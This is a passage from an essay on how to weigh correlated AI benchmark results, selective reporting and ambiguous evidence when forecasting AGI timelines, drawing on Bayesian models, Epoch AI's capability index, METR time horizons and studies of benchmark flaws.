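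*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) applies the effective-number formula to repeated tests of one machine-learning method, and stresses that ρ is the correlation between the tests' errors. The correlation between the observed accuracies can replace it only if somebody has shown how the two are related. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.71 between AI judges on one set of answers and 0.49 on two others, and derived ceilings of about 1.4 and 2.0 effective judges. But two excellent judges would also give highly correlated scores, because both recognise good answers, so those ceilings are right only to the extent that the correlations reflect shared error. Kohli avoided this problem by marking each vote as right or wrong before computing any correlation. Nobody can do that for evidence about AGI in 2035, because the right answer isn't known yet.

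### When two results are worth more than their product

When two results are dependent, learning E₁ can lower the likelihood ratio of E₂ (the second bracket in the chain rule), raise it or leave it unchanged. For example, if E₁ doubles the probability of E₂ under both hypotheses, the ratio stays the same. Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* develops a theory of independent support that draws partly on the philosopher C. S. Peirce. In the terms used here, two results support a hypothesis independently if each has the same weight whether or not the other is known. Conditional independence guarantees this, but the example shows that it isn't necessary.

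The combined ratio is higher than the product of the separate ratios when the second result rules out an alternative explanation for the first. Suppose a model gets a record score if it is truly capable or if the test questions leaked into its training data. To use invented numbers, let the chance that the model is truly capable be 60% under the short hypothesis and 40% under the long one, and let the chance of a leak be 50% under both, independent of capability. The record score then has a probability of 80% under the short hypothesis and 70% under the long one, a ratio of 1.14. An auditor later reports that there was no leak. That report alone has a ratio of 1, because leaks are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the product is still 1.14. But without a leak, only a truly capable model gets the record score, so the combined ratio is 60% to 40%, or 1.5.

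But the probability of a record score without a leak is 30% under the short hypothesis and 20% under the long one, so the two results have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5. They take the forecaster from 50% to 60%, whereas multiplying their separate ratios would have taken her only to 53%. If the auditor had found a leak, the combined ratio would have been 1, and the record score would not have changed her forecast. A report about test procedures can therefore matter more than another record, but a forecaster who scores each item separately would give it no weight.

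Under the formula, two results whose errors tend to point in opposite directions can be worth more than two independent ones. With ρ = −0.5, they are worth four, because their errors partly cancel in the average. Unequal errors can produce even stranger answers. If a second estimate's error is always exactly twice the first's, the errors are perfectly correlated, but doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second gives the exact truth. Real errors are unlikely to follow such an exact pattern. Morrison and Schmittlein showed that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives bizarre results as errors approach this kind of perfect dependence, so a forecaster should distrust any calculation that gives nearly identical sources a lot of weight.

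### Does varied evidence always help?

These calculations seem to favour variety, since results that differ in kind are less likely to share an error. Philosophers call the general claim the variety-of-evidence thesis. Claveau and Grenier state it in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* as the claim that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. The thesis is false in some simple models, though most people find it obvious.

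The best-known counterexample to the idea that correlated results are always weaker evidence than independent ones comes from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In their model, a reliable measuring device gives the right answer and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose a device has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one says "yes" 20% of the time. Two positive answers from separate devices have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.4, but two from the same device have a ratio of 3.8. An unreliable device would rarely say "yes" twice in a row, so the second answer is evidence that the device is reliable, which also strengthens the first answer. If the chance of reliability is 50% instead, separate devices give stronger evidence, with a ratio of 36 compared with 26 for a single device.

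Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random, and showed that the thesis holds again if they are systematically biased. In the example, suppose that one in five unreliable devices always says "yes" and the rest always say "no". After a first "yes", a second "yes" from the same device is certain, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 61%. A "yes" from a second device would take her to 71%.

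Claveau and Grenier later found that the thesis fails in more circumstances than earlier work had suggested, and that it can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Variety of Evidence* (2020) partly defends the thesis. It measures variety by entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, and finds that the thesis holds in many, but not all, of the models examined.

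Whether to repeat an AI benchmark or run a different one depends on what could be wrong with it. If people suspect that a new benchmark produces mostly noise, running it again on the same model can teach them more than running a second benchmark they know equally little about. The more common complaint is that benchmarks measure something other than the ability to do real jobs. Repeating a benchmark can't reveal that systematic bias, so Claveau's version fits better and variety is worth seeking. But the tests have to differ in their possible reasons for error. For example, the physics experiments OPERA and ICARUS both tested whether neutrinos can travel faster than light. Claveau counts them as only partly independent, although separate groups ran them.

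Evidence also often reaches a forecaster second-hand, so she can't see what the sources share. Pilditch and colleagues illustrate this with a third friend, Danny, who listens to Alex and Jessie and passes on only his own verdict about the storm. In their example, his verdict has the same weight whether the other two heard one forecast or two, partly because of the numbers the example uses. If Danny said "storm" only when both friends did, his verdict would favor a storm by about 4.5 to 1 if they had heard two forecasts and 3.25 to 1 if they had heard one. But the listener can work this out only if she knows how Danny reaches his verdict and where his friends got their information. Similarly, someone who reads in a newsletter that it was "another strong week for AI" has to find out elsewhere how many separate results the week contained.

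## How much do AI results depend on one another?

Benchmark scores depend on one another heavily. Epoch AI computed the rank correlation between every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks. This correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. For two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, it was 0.79, and for two from different categories it was 0.68. (The method note below Epoch AI's chart counts 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, probably by mistake.)

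By the effective-number formula, 17 results with a correlation of 0.73 count as about 1.3 independent ones, and adding more benchmarks could not raise the total above 1.4. Choosing benchmarks from different fields hardly helps. Four benchmarks from four different categories count as 1.3 independent results, compared with 1.2 for four from a single category.

The formula uses a slightly different correlation from the one Epoch AI measured, so the figure of 1.3 is only a rough guide. Its accuracy depends on what the benchmarks have in common.

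### One large dimension and several candidates for a second

Principal-component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum would account for much of the variation.

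Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the scores behind the ECI. The first component, which Epoch AI calls "general capability", captures about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average. The second component is barely larger than what random data of the same shape would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at vision and hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as that of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which had the five highest scores on the component.

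The first component's share of the variance has a simple link to the effective number. If all pairs of benchmarks have the same correlation ρ, and the scores are standardised, the share is

[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

This share is 1 divided by the effective number of independent results, so a share of 50% corresponds to two independent results and a share of 90% to 1.1. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, but this formula gives a rough way to compare studies that report only components.

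Several recent studies also find one dominant dimension. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In blocks of the data with no missing scores, the first component accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance, and the first two together for more than 90%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treated models like people taking an intelligence test. It found that one dimension accounted for 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models and found a single factor. The other two studies are *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers 54 benchmarks of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools),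 and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which covers 23 cybersecurity tasks.

| Data | Share of the first component | Rough effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scores behind the ECI | about 50% | 2.0 |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, 54 benchmarks, 8 models | 74% | 1.4 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 10 benchmarks, 156 models | 75% | 1.3 |
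| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 4 to 13 benchmarks, 6 to 42 models | 78% to 90% | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Krakauer, 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% | 1.1 |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, 23 tasks, 10 models | 95% | 1.05 |

The studies agree much less about the second dimension. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found one that separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the second dimension reflects the harness, the software that connects a model to its task, so part of what looks like a difference in skill comes from that software. Krakauer found signs of a split between step-by-step reasoning and recall after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, when the first component's share fell to 64%. That figure comes from only four models, and he calls his results provisional. One dimension still dominates Zeng and Papailiopoulos's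 data, which run to May 2026 and include 51 reasoning models.

The clearest case for several dimensions comes from smaller, openly available models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. Kearns thought this factor was largely a stand-in for model size. When he included size in the analysis and allowed for scores levelling off, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Benchmarks may therefore measure several abilities that usually rise together because developers build bigger models.

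Highly correlated benchmarks also leave some capabilities unmeasured. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) shows mathematically that a redundant set of benchmarks, however large, probes only a few independent directions in the space of possible capabilities. A hundred record scores could leave a forecaster with no information about an ability that AGI needs but none of the benchmarks measures.

### How the ECI turns many scores into one

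Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They assume that each model m has a single capability C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The method can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models link their benchmarks.

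The formula fits equally well if one adds the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or stretches the scale and adjusts the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's ECI can shift when new scores for other models arrive.

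A forecaster who uses the ECI counts general capability once, rather than once per benchmark. This removes one kind of double counting, but not every kind. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any new questions.

She also shouldn't add the underlying scores afterwards, or treat METR's time horizon as a fully separate measure. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of the time horizon. On models they had held back, the line accounted for 85% of the variation. Both measures have risen for years, which makes a close fit easier to get, but a forecaster who knows a new model's ECI can still predict its time horizon fairly well.

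### Why the 1.3 is only indicative

Epoch AI calculates its correlations across models, some of which were released years apart. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any two benchmarks would rank those two models in the same order. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations.

A forecaster already knows that models improve, so she needs to know whether surprises tend to occur together. Suppose she assumes the short hypothesis is true and predicts the next model's scores on two benchmarks. If the model beats her prediction on the first, how likely is it to beat her prediction on the second? Nobody seems to have measured this, but two studies come closer to doing so than the raw correlations do.

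Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlated the deviations from those lines. This lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Kearns removed the effect of model size, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. If Epoch AI's 17 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.71 or 0.48, they would count as 1.4 or 2.0 independent results, respectively, instead of 1.3. The correlation would have to drop to 0.15 for them to count as five.

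Neither study fixes the timeline hypothesis, as the formula requires, but for results this weak that would hardly change the correlation.

Seventeen highly correlated benchmark scores may together measure general capability very well. But they can show only how capable the models of 2026 are, and even someone who knew that AGI would arrive by 2035 would be unsure of that in advance. If that capability level has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for AGI by 2035, a forecaster who starts at 50% will end at about 55%, however many more benchmarks measure it.

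### One release, one trend, one set of tasks

Developers now publish dozens of scores with each model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted 40 language benchmarks in the Qwen3.5 release and 43 in the Kimi K2.5 release. They tested how much information the extra scores add by using five scores from each of 27 new models, along with data on older models, to predict the new models' remaining scores. The median error was 4.8 percentage points, which is less than the shift of more than five points that can come from changing the harness, the software that runs the test.

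After seeing five scores from a release, a forecaster should therefore be able to predict most of the others whichever hypothesis is true, so given the first five, those scores have likelihood ratios close to 1. Scores far from their predictions deserve more attention. The median error was 4.8, so half the predictions missed by more, and a score 20 points away from its prediction could show an unusual strength, a weakness or a faulty test.

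Successive points on a trend overlap in a similar way. If people with short and long timelines both expect time horizons to keep doubling every four months, the next point on the line has a likelihood ratio near 1. A point would have more weight if it were far enough off the line to rule out ordinary noise.

Two trends can also speed up at the same time. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of capability growth nearly doubled from about April 2024, and in METR's data the doubling time of time horizons appeared to fall from seven months to four in the same year. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two measures track each other closely. Ho and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data that contained no acceleration, and it reported one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would have a likelihood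 ratio of only 1 / 0.38, or 2.6, in favour of an acceleration. The ratio in favour of AGI by 2035 would be smaller still, since growth might speed up under long timelines too.

All the points on METR's chart come from the same tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January 2026 version of the suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a skilled human eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had just 14 tasks. If those 14 suited AI systems unusually well, the results for every leading model that year were too high.

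METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error that METR's time horizon estimates shared until March 2026. METR estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. An unneeded penalty term made all the curves too shallow, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so progress looked slightly too fast. Fixing the error cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

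Other corrections could also move many points at once. METR thinks errors in the task lengths may inflate the leading models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by roughly 30%, but it can't rule out any cut from zero to 60%. METR calculates its published error bars separately for each model, so they don't show how such errors would shift several models' horizons together.

Some changes in the method affect some models more than others. Removing the suite's public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to just over seven. METR attributes this mainly to a few AI research tasks on which that model did especially well. So the points on the chart depend strongly on one another, but a correlation of 1 would overstate that dependence.

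### Shared money and shared opinions

Even scores on tests with no questions in common can rise together, because developers are paying for progress on all of them. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay for progress on each because customers want models that can do many things.

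The same run of record results would mean different things to a forecaster in the two worlds. In the deep world, progress in mathematics and coding suggests progress on tasks that nobody has tested, while in the contingent world it mostly shows what developers bought training data for. Epoch AI expects broad progress in the contingent world to last only as long as growth and investment do. It sees Claudiness as slight evidence for that world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. An unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

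Investment also links benchmark scores to other kinds of news. A large funding round pays for chips, the chips train a stronger model, and the model brings in revenue, which attracts the next round. A forecaster who counts the funding, the data centre, the scores and the revenue as four independent signs of short timelines is counting parts of one process. A financial crisis could reverse all four within a year, and counting those reversals as four independent signs of long timelines would be the same mistake.

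Forecasters' opinions overlap too. *A potential problem with group epistemics* gives an example in which Alice studies the evidence and becomes more confident that AGI will arrive within 20 years. Bob studies mostly the same evidence and reaches a similar view. He then raises his confidence again because Alice agrees with him, even though her view adds almost nothing he hadn't already counted.

In the post's simple model, ten people each receive one new piece of evidence, in order, and see the beliefs of everybody before them. If the tenth person treats those beliefs as independent, she counts the first piece ten times, the second nine times, and so on, for a total of 55 pieces instead of 10. Starting from 50%, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for each piece, she would reach more than 99.99%, while the correct conclusion is 86%.

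Real forecasters are more careful than this, but many of them watch the same charts. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a forecaster who had since joined METR wrote that their own software forecasts from 14 January already felt much too conservative a month later, using METR's time horizons as the measure. If ten forecasters shorten their timelines after the same METR update, someone who has already counted that update should give their agreement very little extra weight. The forecasters could still add separate evidence by noticing something in the data that this person missed.

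### Scores that developers choose not to publish

Developers decide which results to announce. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give both about half and about four-fifths as the share of their scores that came from the model's own developer. Kearns cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on models' answers.

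In the running example, a result has a 60% chance of being high under the short hypothesis and a 50% chance under the long one, so each high result has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the results are independent and all five benchmarks that a developer named in advance come out high, the combined ratio is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and the forecaster's probability for the short hypothesis rises from 50% to 71%.

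Now suppose that the developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the best five, and the table again shows five high scores. It would show them whenever at least five of the 20 came out high, which has a probability of 99.97% under the short hypothesis and 99.41% under the long one. The likelihood ratio is 1.006, so the forecaster should move from 50% to 50.1%. Even if the scores are accurate, she learns almost nothing from them, because she would nearly always have seen five high scores under either hypothesis.

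The 15 missing scores should affect her estimate differently depending on how the developer chose which scores to publish. If the table is always limited to five scores, she learns nothing more from the missing ones and can stay at 50%. If the developer publishes every high score, each missing score must be low, with a ratio of 0.8. Five high and 15 low results have a combined ratio of 0.09, which would lower her probability of AGI by 2035 to 8%.

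Silence is easier to interpret when a developer usually reports a particular benchmark. Suppose it publishes a high score 90% of the time and a low one 20% of the time. The probability of silence is then

- short hypothesis: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38
- long hypothesis: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45

The ratio is 0.84, so a missing score lowers her estimate from 50% to 46%, compared with 44% for a published low score. If the developer had stopped running the benchmark because it was too easy, the ratio would be close to 1. She has to judge how likely that was before she lowers her estimate because of a missing score.

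Independent testers reduce the problem if they publish all their results. Epoch AI supplements developers' figures with its own tests and outside leaderboards partly for this reason. But testers still choose which models and benchmarks to run, and Epoch AI's author suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention. Selection can therefore favour bad results as well as good ones.

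### A faulty test that everyone used

SWE-bench Verified shows how one test can put the same error into many announcements. It has 500 tasks, each taken from a real problem in one of 12 open-source projects, and a model solves a task if its code passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and scores on it became a standard part of leading model releases, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

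In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to stop relying on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working code. A model that could pass none of them would score at most about 84%, however good it was. OpenAI also found that models had trained on solutions to the tasks, which could raise their scores.

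A forecaster might have read the slowdown in these scores as a sign of long timelines, when faulty tests caused part of it. She might also have read a high score as a sign of short timelines, when the model had partly memorised the answers. A second developer's score on the same benchmark would have seemed to confirm either reading.

Correlations between benchmarks are a poor way to detect errors that affect all models equally. If a faulty test takes ten points from every model, the models stay in the same order and the correlation with other benchmarks doesn't change. Zeng and Papailiopoulos in fact report that SWE-bench Verified correlates strongly with two sets of mathematics problems. Epoch AI's 0.73 is too high for a forecaster's purposes because of the trend over time, but it also misses these shared errors.

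The error spreads further when other measures use the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is an input to the ECI, though Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. If all developers move to it, any faults in its tasks will also affect all their scores, so the switch gives forecasters only one new source of evidence about coding.

### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

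Results from outside the benchmarks are more likely to have errors that benchmark results don't share. In a field study of productivity, which compares how much work people finish with and without AI, the choice of workers and tasks can inflate the result, but leaked test questions can't. The results of an adoption survey depend on who answers and how they understand "using AI". Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, although low prices can raise usage, and fashion can raise spending before anybody knows whether AI helps. Measures of research automation track how much of AI development AI systems already do, which is closer to what many people with short timelines are predicting.

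These sources are still not independent. Field studies and surveys cover the same few models as the benchmarks, often after a delay, so a productivity gain measured this year may reflect a capability that a forecaster already counted last year. Strong benchmark scores also persuade firms to adopt AI, which raises survey figures and revenue. Developers usually measure research automation themselves, on their own staff and by their own definitions, and they have the same reasons to publish favorable numbers as they do with benchmarks.

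A few sources of different kinds can provide more evidence than a long table of benchmark scores. Suppose a forecaster has one benchmark index, one field study, one adoption survey and one revenue figure, with an invented correlation of 0.3 between any two. The four would count as 2.1 independent results, while Epoch AI's 17 benchmarks count as 1.3. If the correlation were 0.7, the four would also count as only 1.3.

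Evidence that is independent of other results can still be weak. For example, a survey showing rapid growth in AI adoption may barely change a forecaster's timeline, since people with long timelines also expect firms to buy useful software.

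## What if it is unclear which way a result points?

Weak results have likelihood ratios close to 1, so a small misjudgement can put a ratio on the wrong side of 1. Suppose a forecaster collects 50 independent results and gives each a ratio of 1.1. The product is 1.1^50, or about 117 to 1 for the short hypothesis, which takes her from 50% to 99%. If the correct ratio was 0.95, the product should have been about 13 to 1 against the short hypothesis, which would have taken her to 7%. If each result has a 50% chance under the long hypothesis, she would make this error by putting its chance under the short one at 55% when the right figure is 47.5%, a difference of only 7.5 percentage points.

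Collecting more results doesn't help. Each one adds 0.095 to the total weight she calculates and 0.147 to the error in that total, so the error stays about one and a half times as large as the apparent evidence. Random errors would do less harm because they partly cancel. After 50 results, random errors of 0.147 would typically put her total off by about 1, compared with 7.3 if the errors are all in the same direction. Errors in weighing AI news probably are in the same direction, since a forecaster tends to base all her ratios on one view of what benchmark scores mean.

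*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* suggests that if a forecaster's likelihood ratios multiply to a huge number but nothing seemed revelatory, an error in the ratios is more likely than a giant update the forecaster missed.

If she can say only that the ratio is between 0.95 and 1.1 for all 50 results, her credence could be anywhere from 7% to 99%. To narrow that range, she has to decide how likely each interpretation of the results is.

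### Two readings of the same results

Suppose there are two possible readings of a high benchmark score. On the bullish reading, high scores have a 55% chance if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 50% chance if it doesn't, because real capability drives them. On the bearish reading, the two figures are reversed, perhaps because laboratories that run out of deeper progress tune their models to the tests. The forecaster doesn't know which reading is right, but the same one applies to every score. This leaves four possible worlds:

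| | Bullish reading is right | Bearish reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2035 | 55% of scores are high | 50% are high |
| AGI later or never | 50% are high | 55% are high |

Say she sees n scores, of which k are high. Let R be the probability of those scores at a rate of 55% divided by their probability at a rate of 50%:

R = 1.1^k × 0.9^(n − k)

Let c be her confidence in the bullish reading, which she holds whether AGI is near or far. The short hypothesis implies a rate of 55% with probability c and 50% with probability 1 − c, and the long hypothesis implies the opposite. The likelihood ratio of all the scores together is therefore

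combined ratio = [cR + (1 − c)] / [c + (1 − c)R]

If c is 0.5, the top and bottom are equal whatever R is, so the ratio is always 1 and no number of scores can change her forecast.

If c is 0.8, the ratio is (0.8R + 0.2) / (0.2R + 0.8). This approaches 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, as R grows without limit, and 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4, as R shrinks towards zero. If she starts at 50%, even unlimited data therefore can't move her above 80% or below 20%.

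The table shows why she gets stuck. If the long-run rate turns out to be 55%, either AGI is near and the bullish reading is right, or AGI is far and the bearish reading is right. These two cases began with probabilities of 40% and 10%. All future scores are equally likely in both cases, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1. In general, the limit is c / (1 − c). A forecaster who starts at 50% can never become more confident in the short hypothesis than she was in the bullish reading.

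She could easily miss this limit by averaging over the two readings one score at a time. A single high score has a 54% chance under the short hypothesis and a 51% chance under the long one, a ratio of 1.06. Multiplying this ratio across 50 high scores would give her 17 to 1 and a credence of 95%. The correct ratio is 3.9 to 1, which gives 80%. Multiplying would be right only if each score had its own reading, independent of the others. A shared reading makes the scores dependent even if she assumes one hypothesis is true, as a shared error does.

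### Why two careful people may never agree

An enthusiast starts at 90% and a sceptic at 10%, and both are 80% confident in the bullish reading. If they see an endless stream of scores, 55% of them high, the enthusiast ends at 97% and the sceptic at 31%. The sceptic thinks the bearish reading is probably right (69%), because it explains the scores without requiring a conclusion he finds unlikely. Neither has made a mistake, yet they stay more than 65 percentage points apart. They would have converged if they had known the likelihood ratios.

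Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) prove a general version of this in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*. Two people watch the same endless stream of signals. Given the true state of the world, the signals are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but neither person is sure what that distribution is. The main condition is "full support", which means that for every possible state, each person considers every long-run frequency of signals at least slightly possible. They therefore never rule out that a signal points the opposite way from what they think.

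Under these conditions, neither person ever becomes certain of the truth. If they start with different credences but interpret signals in the same way, they will still disagree after infinitely many signals, and both can know this in advance. Agreement also fails under a weaker condition, where both people allow just two frequencies, 30% and 70%, in each state and think 30% is likelier in one state and 70% in the other.

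This is consistent with the convergence theorems of Doob and of Blackwell and Dubins. Doob's theorem requires different hypotheses to imply different data, and two of the four worlds in the table imply the same data. Blackwell and Dubins proved that people's predictions of future signals converge. In the example, the enthusiast and the sceptic both end up expecting 55% of the next scores to be high, and they disagree only about what that implies for AGI.

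Two people can be unsure how strong the signals are and still eventually agree. Acemoglu and colleagues show that they will if both are certain that one kind of signal will be the majority under one hypothesis and the minority under the other. But this requires a known dividing line, here 50%. A forecaster who knows that high scores are more common under short timelines, but not how common they are under either hypothesis, could see high scores 55% of the time and still not know which hypothesis that supports.

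*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that a little uncertainty about how to interpret signals can cause a lot of disagreement. Suppose one person expects 70% of signals to be high in state A and 30% in state B, while another expects 71% and 29%. Both allow only a tiny margin around their figures and a small probability that the signals mean nothing. If the rate settles at 70%, the first person becomes nearly certain of state A. The second sees a rate she thought almost impossible, concludes that the signals mean nothing and returns to her starting credence. Before seeing any signals, each person expects to learn the truth and expects the other to fail. If they start at one-third and two-thirds, the gap between them never falls below about a third.

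The result depends on how much probability people give to frequencies far from the one they expect. In the paper's main example, people who are nearly certain what frequency to expect will nearly agree if that probability falls off as quickly as in a normal distribution, but they can still disagree substantially if it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. A slow decline arises naturally when someone is unsure of the model itself, as anyone who forecasts AGI seems to be.

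Acemoglu and colleagues also show that a long run of similar signals can make people doubt the signals. Detecting nuclear residue at three sites in a country looks like strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but detecting it everywhere suggests that the detectors are faulty. Similarly, someone who sees record scores on every benchmark may reasonably start to question the benchmarks.

These theorems concern infinite streams of signals, but forecasters will see only finitely many before 2036. If uncertainty about the signals is small enough, two people's credences can also stay close for a long time before they separate. But the limit would affect a forecaster who is only 80% sure of her reading much sooner. About 588 mixed scores would move her from 50% to 95% if she were certain of the bullish reading, but only to about 77% if she were 80% confident in it.

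### When fast growth looked like a coming halt

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the largest AI training runs used 300,000 times as much computing power as six years earlier, and that this was doubling about every three and a half months. Many people took this as a sign of short timelines. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* argued that absolute limits were still far away, since the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would soon end.

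Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that the same trend couldn't last. He estimated that the largest experiment cost about $10 million and that this cost was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would reach $200 billion in five or six years, or 1% of US GDP, a similar share to the Manhattan Project's. Even with much cheaper specialised chips, he thought the trend could continue for at most about ten years. Some people concluded that an AI winter, a collapse in progress and funding, would follow unless AGI arrived first.

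But Carey also made the strongest case for the bullish reading. Based on a median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a brain, the trend would provide enough within 3.5 years to simulate a human brain for 18 years. If researchers found a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, that might be enough for human-level AI before the money ran out.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, made a different bearish argument, which doesn't depend on a budget limit. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they must have overestimated how much progress each increase in compute was buying. *On AI and Compute* explains the disagreement with a simple equation:

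capability = compute × algorithms

If compute turns out to be higher than expected, an optimist who holds her view of the algorithms fixed concludes that capability must be higher too. Garfinkel takes the capability of existing systems as already known, so he concludes that their algorithms must be worse than expected. Both inferences are valid given their assumptions. Garfinkel's is stronger for systems that people have already tested, while the optimist's is stronger if AGI mainly requires passing some threshold of compute.

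The trend soon broke. According to *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, still warned that the growth OpenAI had described could not continue for long. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives researchers' revised doubling times as five to six months since the early 2010s, and ten months for the largest corporate models.

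Carey was right that the trend would end, but AI progress continued. By Garfinkel's reasoning, the revised figures should have counted as evidence for short timelines. If compute had grown more slowly than people thought, each increase had produced more progress, and the growth was easier to sustain.

A similar argument now applies to METR's time horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that

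future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The paper uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows, and so predicts later dates for long time horizons. For a given past growth in horizons, faster past compute growth leads to a slower forecast, as Garfinkel's argument implies. Suppose horizons and compute both doubled twice a year, and compute will now double once a year. Horizons should then double once a year too. If compute had instead doubled three times a year, the forecast would be two horizon doublings every three years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, instead cut its estimate of the current doubling time in 2026, partly because newer models had stayed on the fast trend. Both forecasts start from METR's measurements, but only the paper's ties future horizon growth to compute in this way.

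### High scores and modest effects on work

By 2026, models had saturated many benchmarks, while the measured effects of AI on work remained modest. Here too, some people see evidence for shorter AGI timelines and others see evidence for longer ones.

On the bearish reading, Kapoor and Narayanan are right to doubt that high scores show a model can do real jobs. If a model matches experts on a test but changes little in a workplace, the test must leave out much of what experts do, such as handling unclear instructions or noticing their own mistakes. Each new record score without a matching effect on work then strengthens the case that scores are a poor guide to AGI.

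On the bullish reading, larger effects will come later. Firms need time to reorganise, and field studies lag behind the newest models. AI could also speed up AI research in a few laboratories long before it changes the average office, and many short timelines depend mainly on that speed-up. If so, modest effects across the economy would be about as likely under short timelines as under long ones.

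Both readings fit the present facts, so another saturated benchmark would do little to decide between them. The bearish reading becomes harder to defend if AI's effects grow quickly once firms reorganise, while the bullish reading becomes harder to defend if those effects stay small in firms that have already reorganised.

### What can settle a reading

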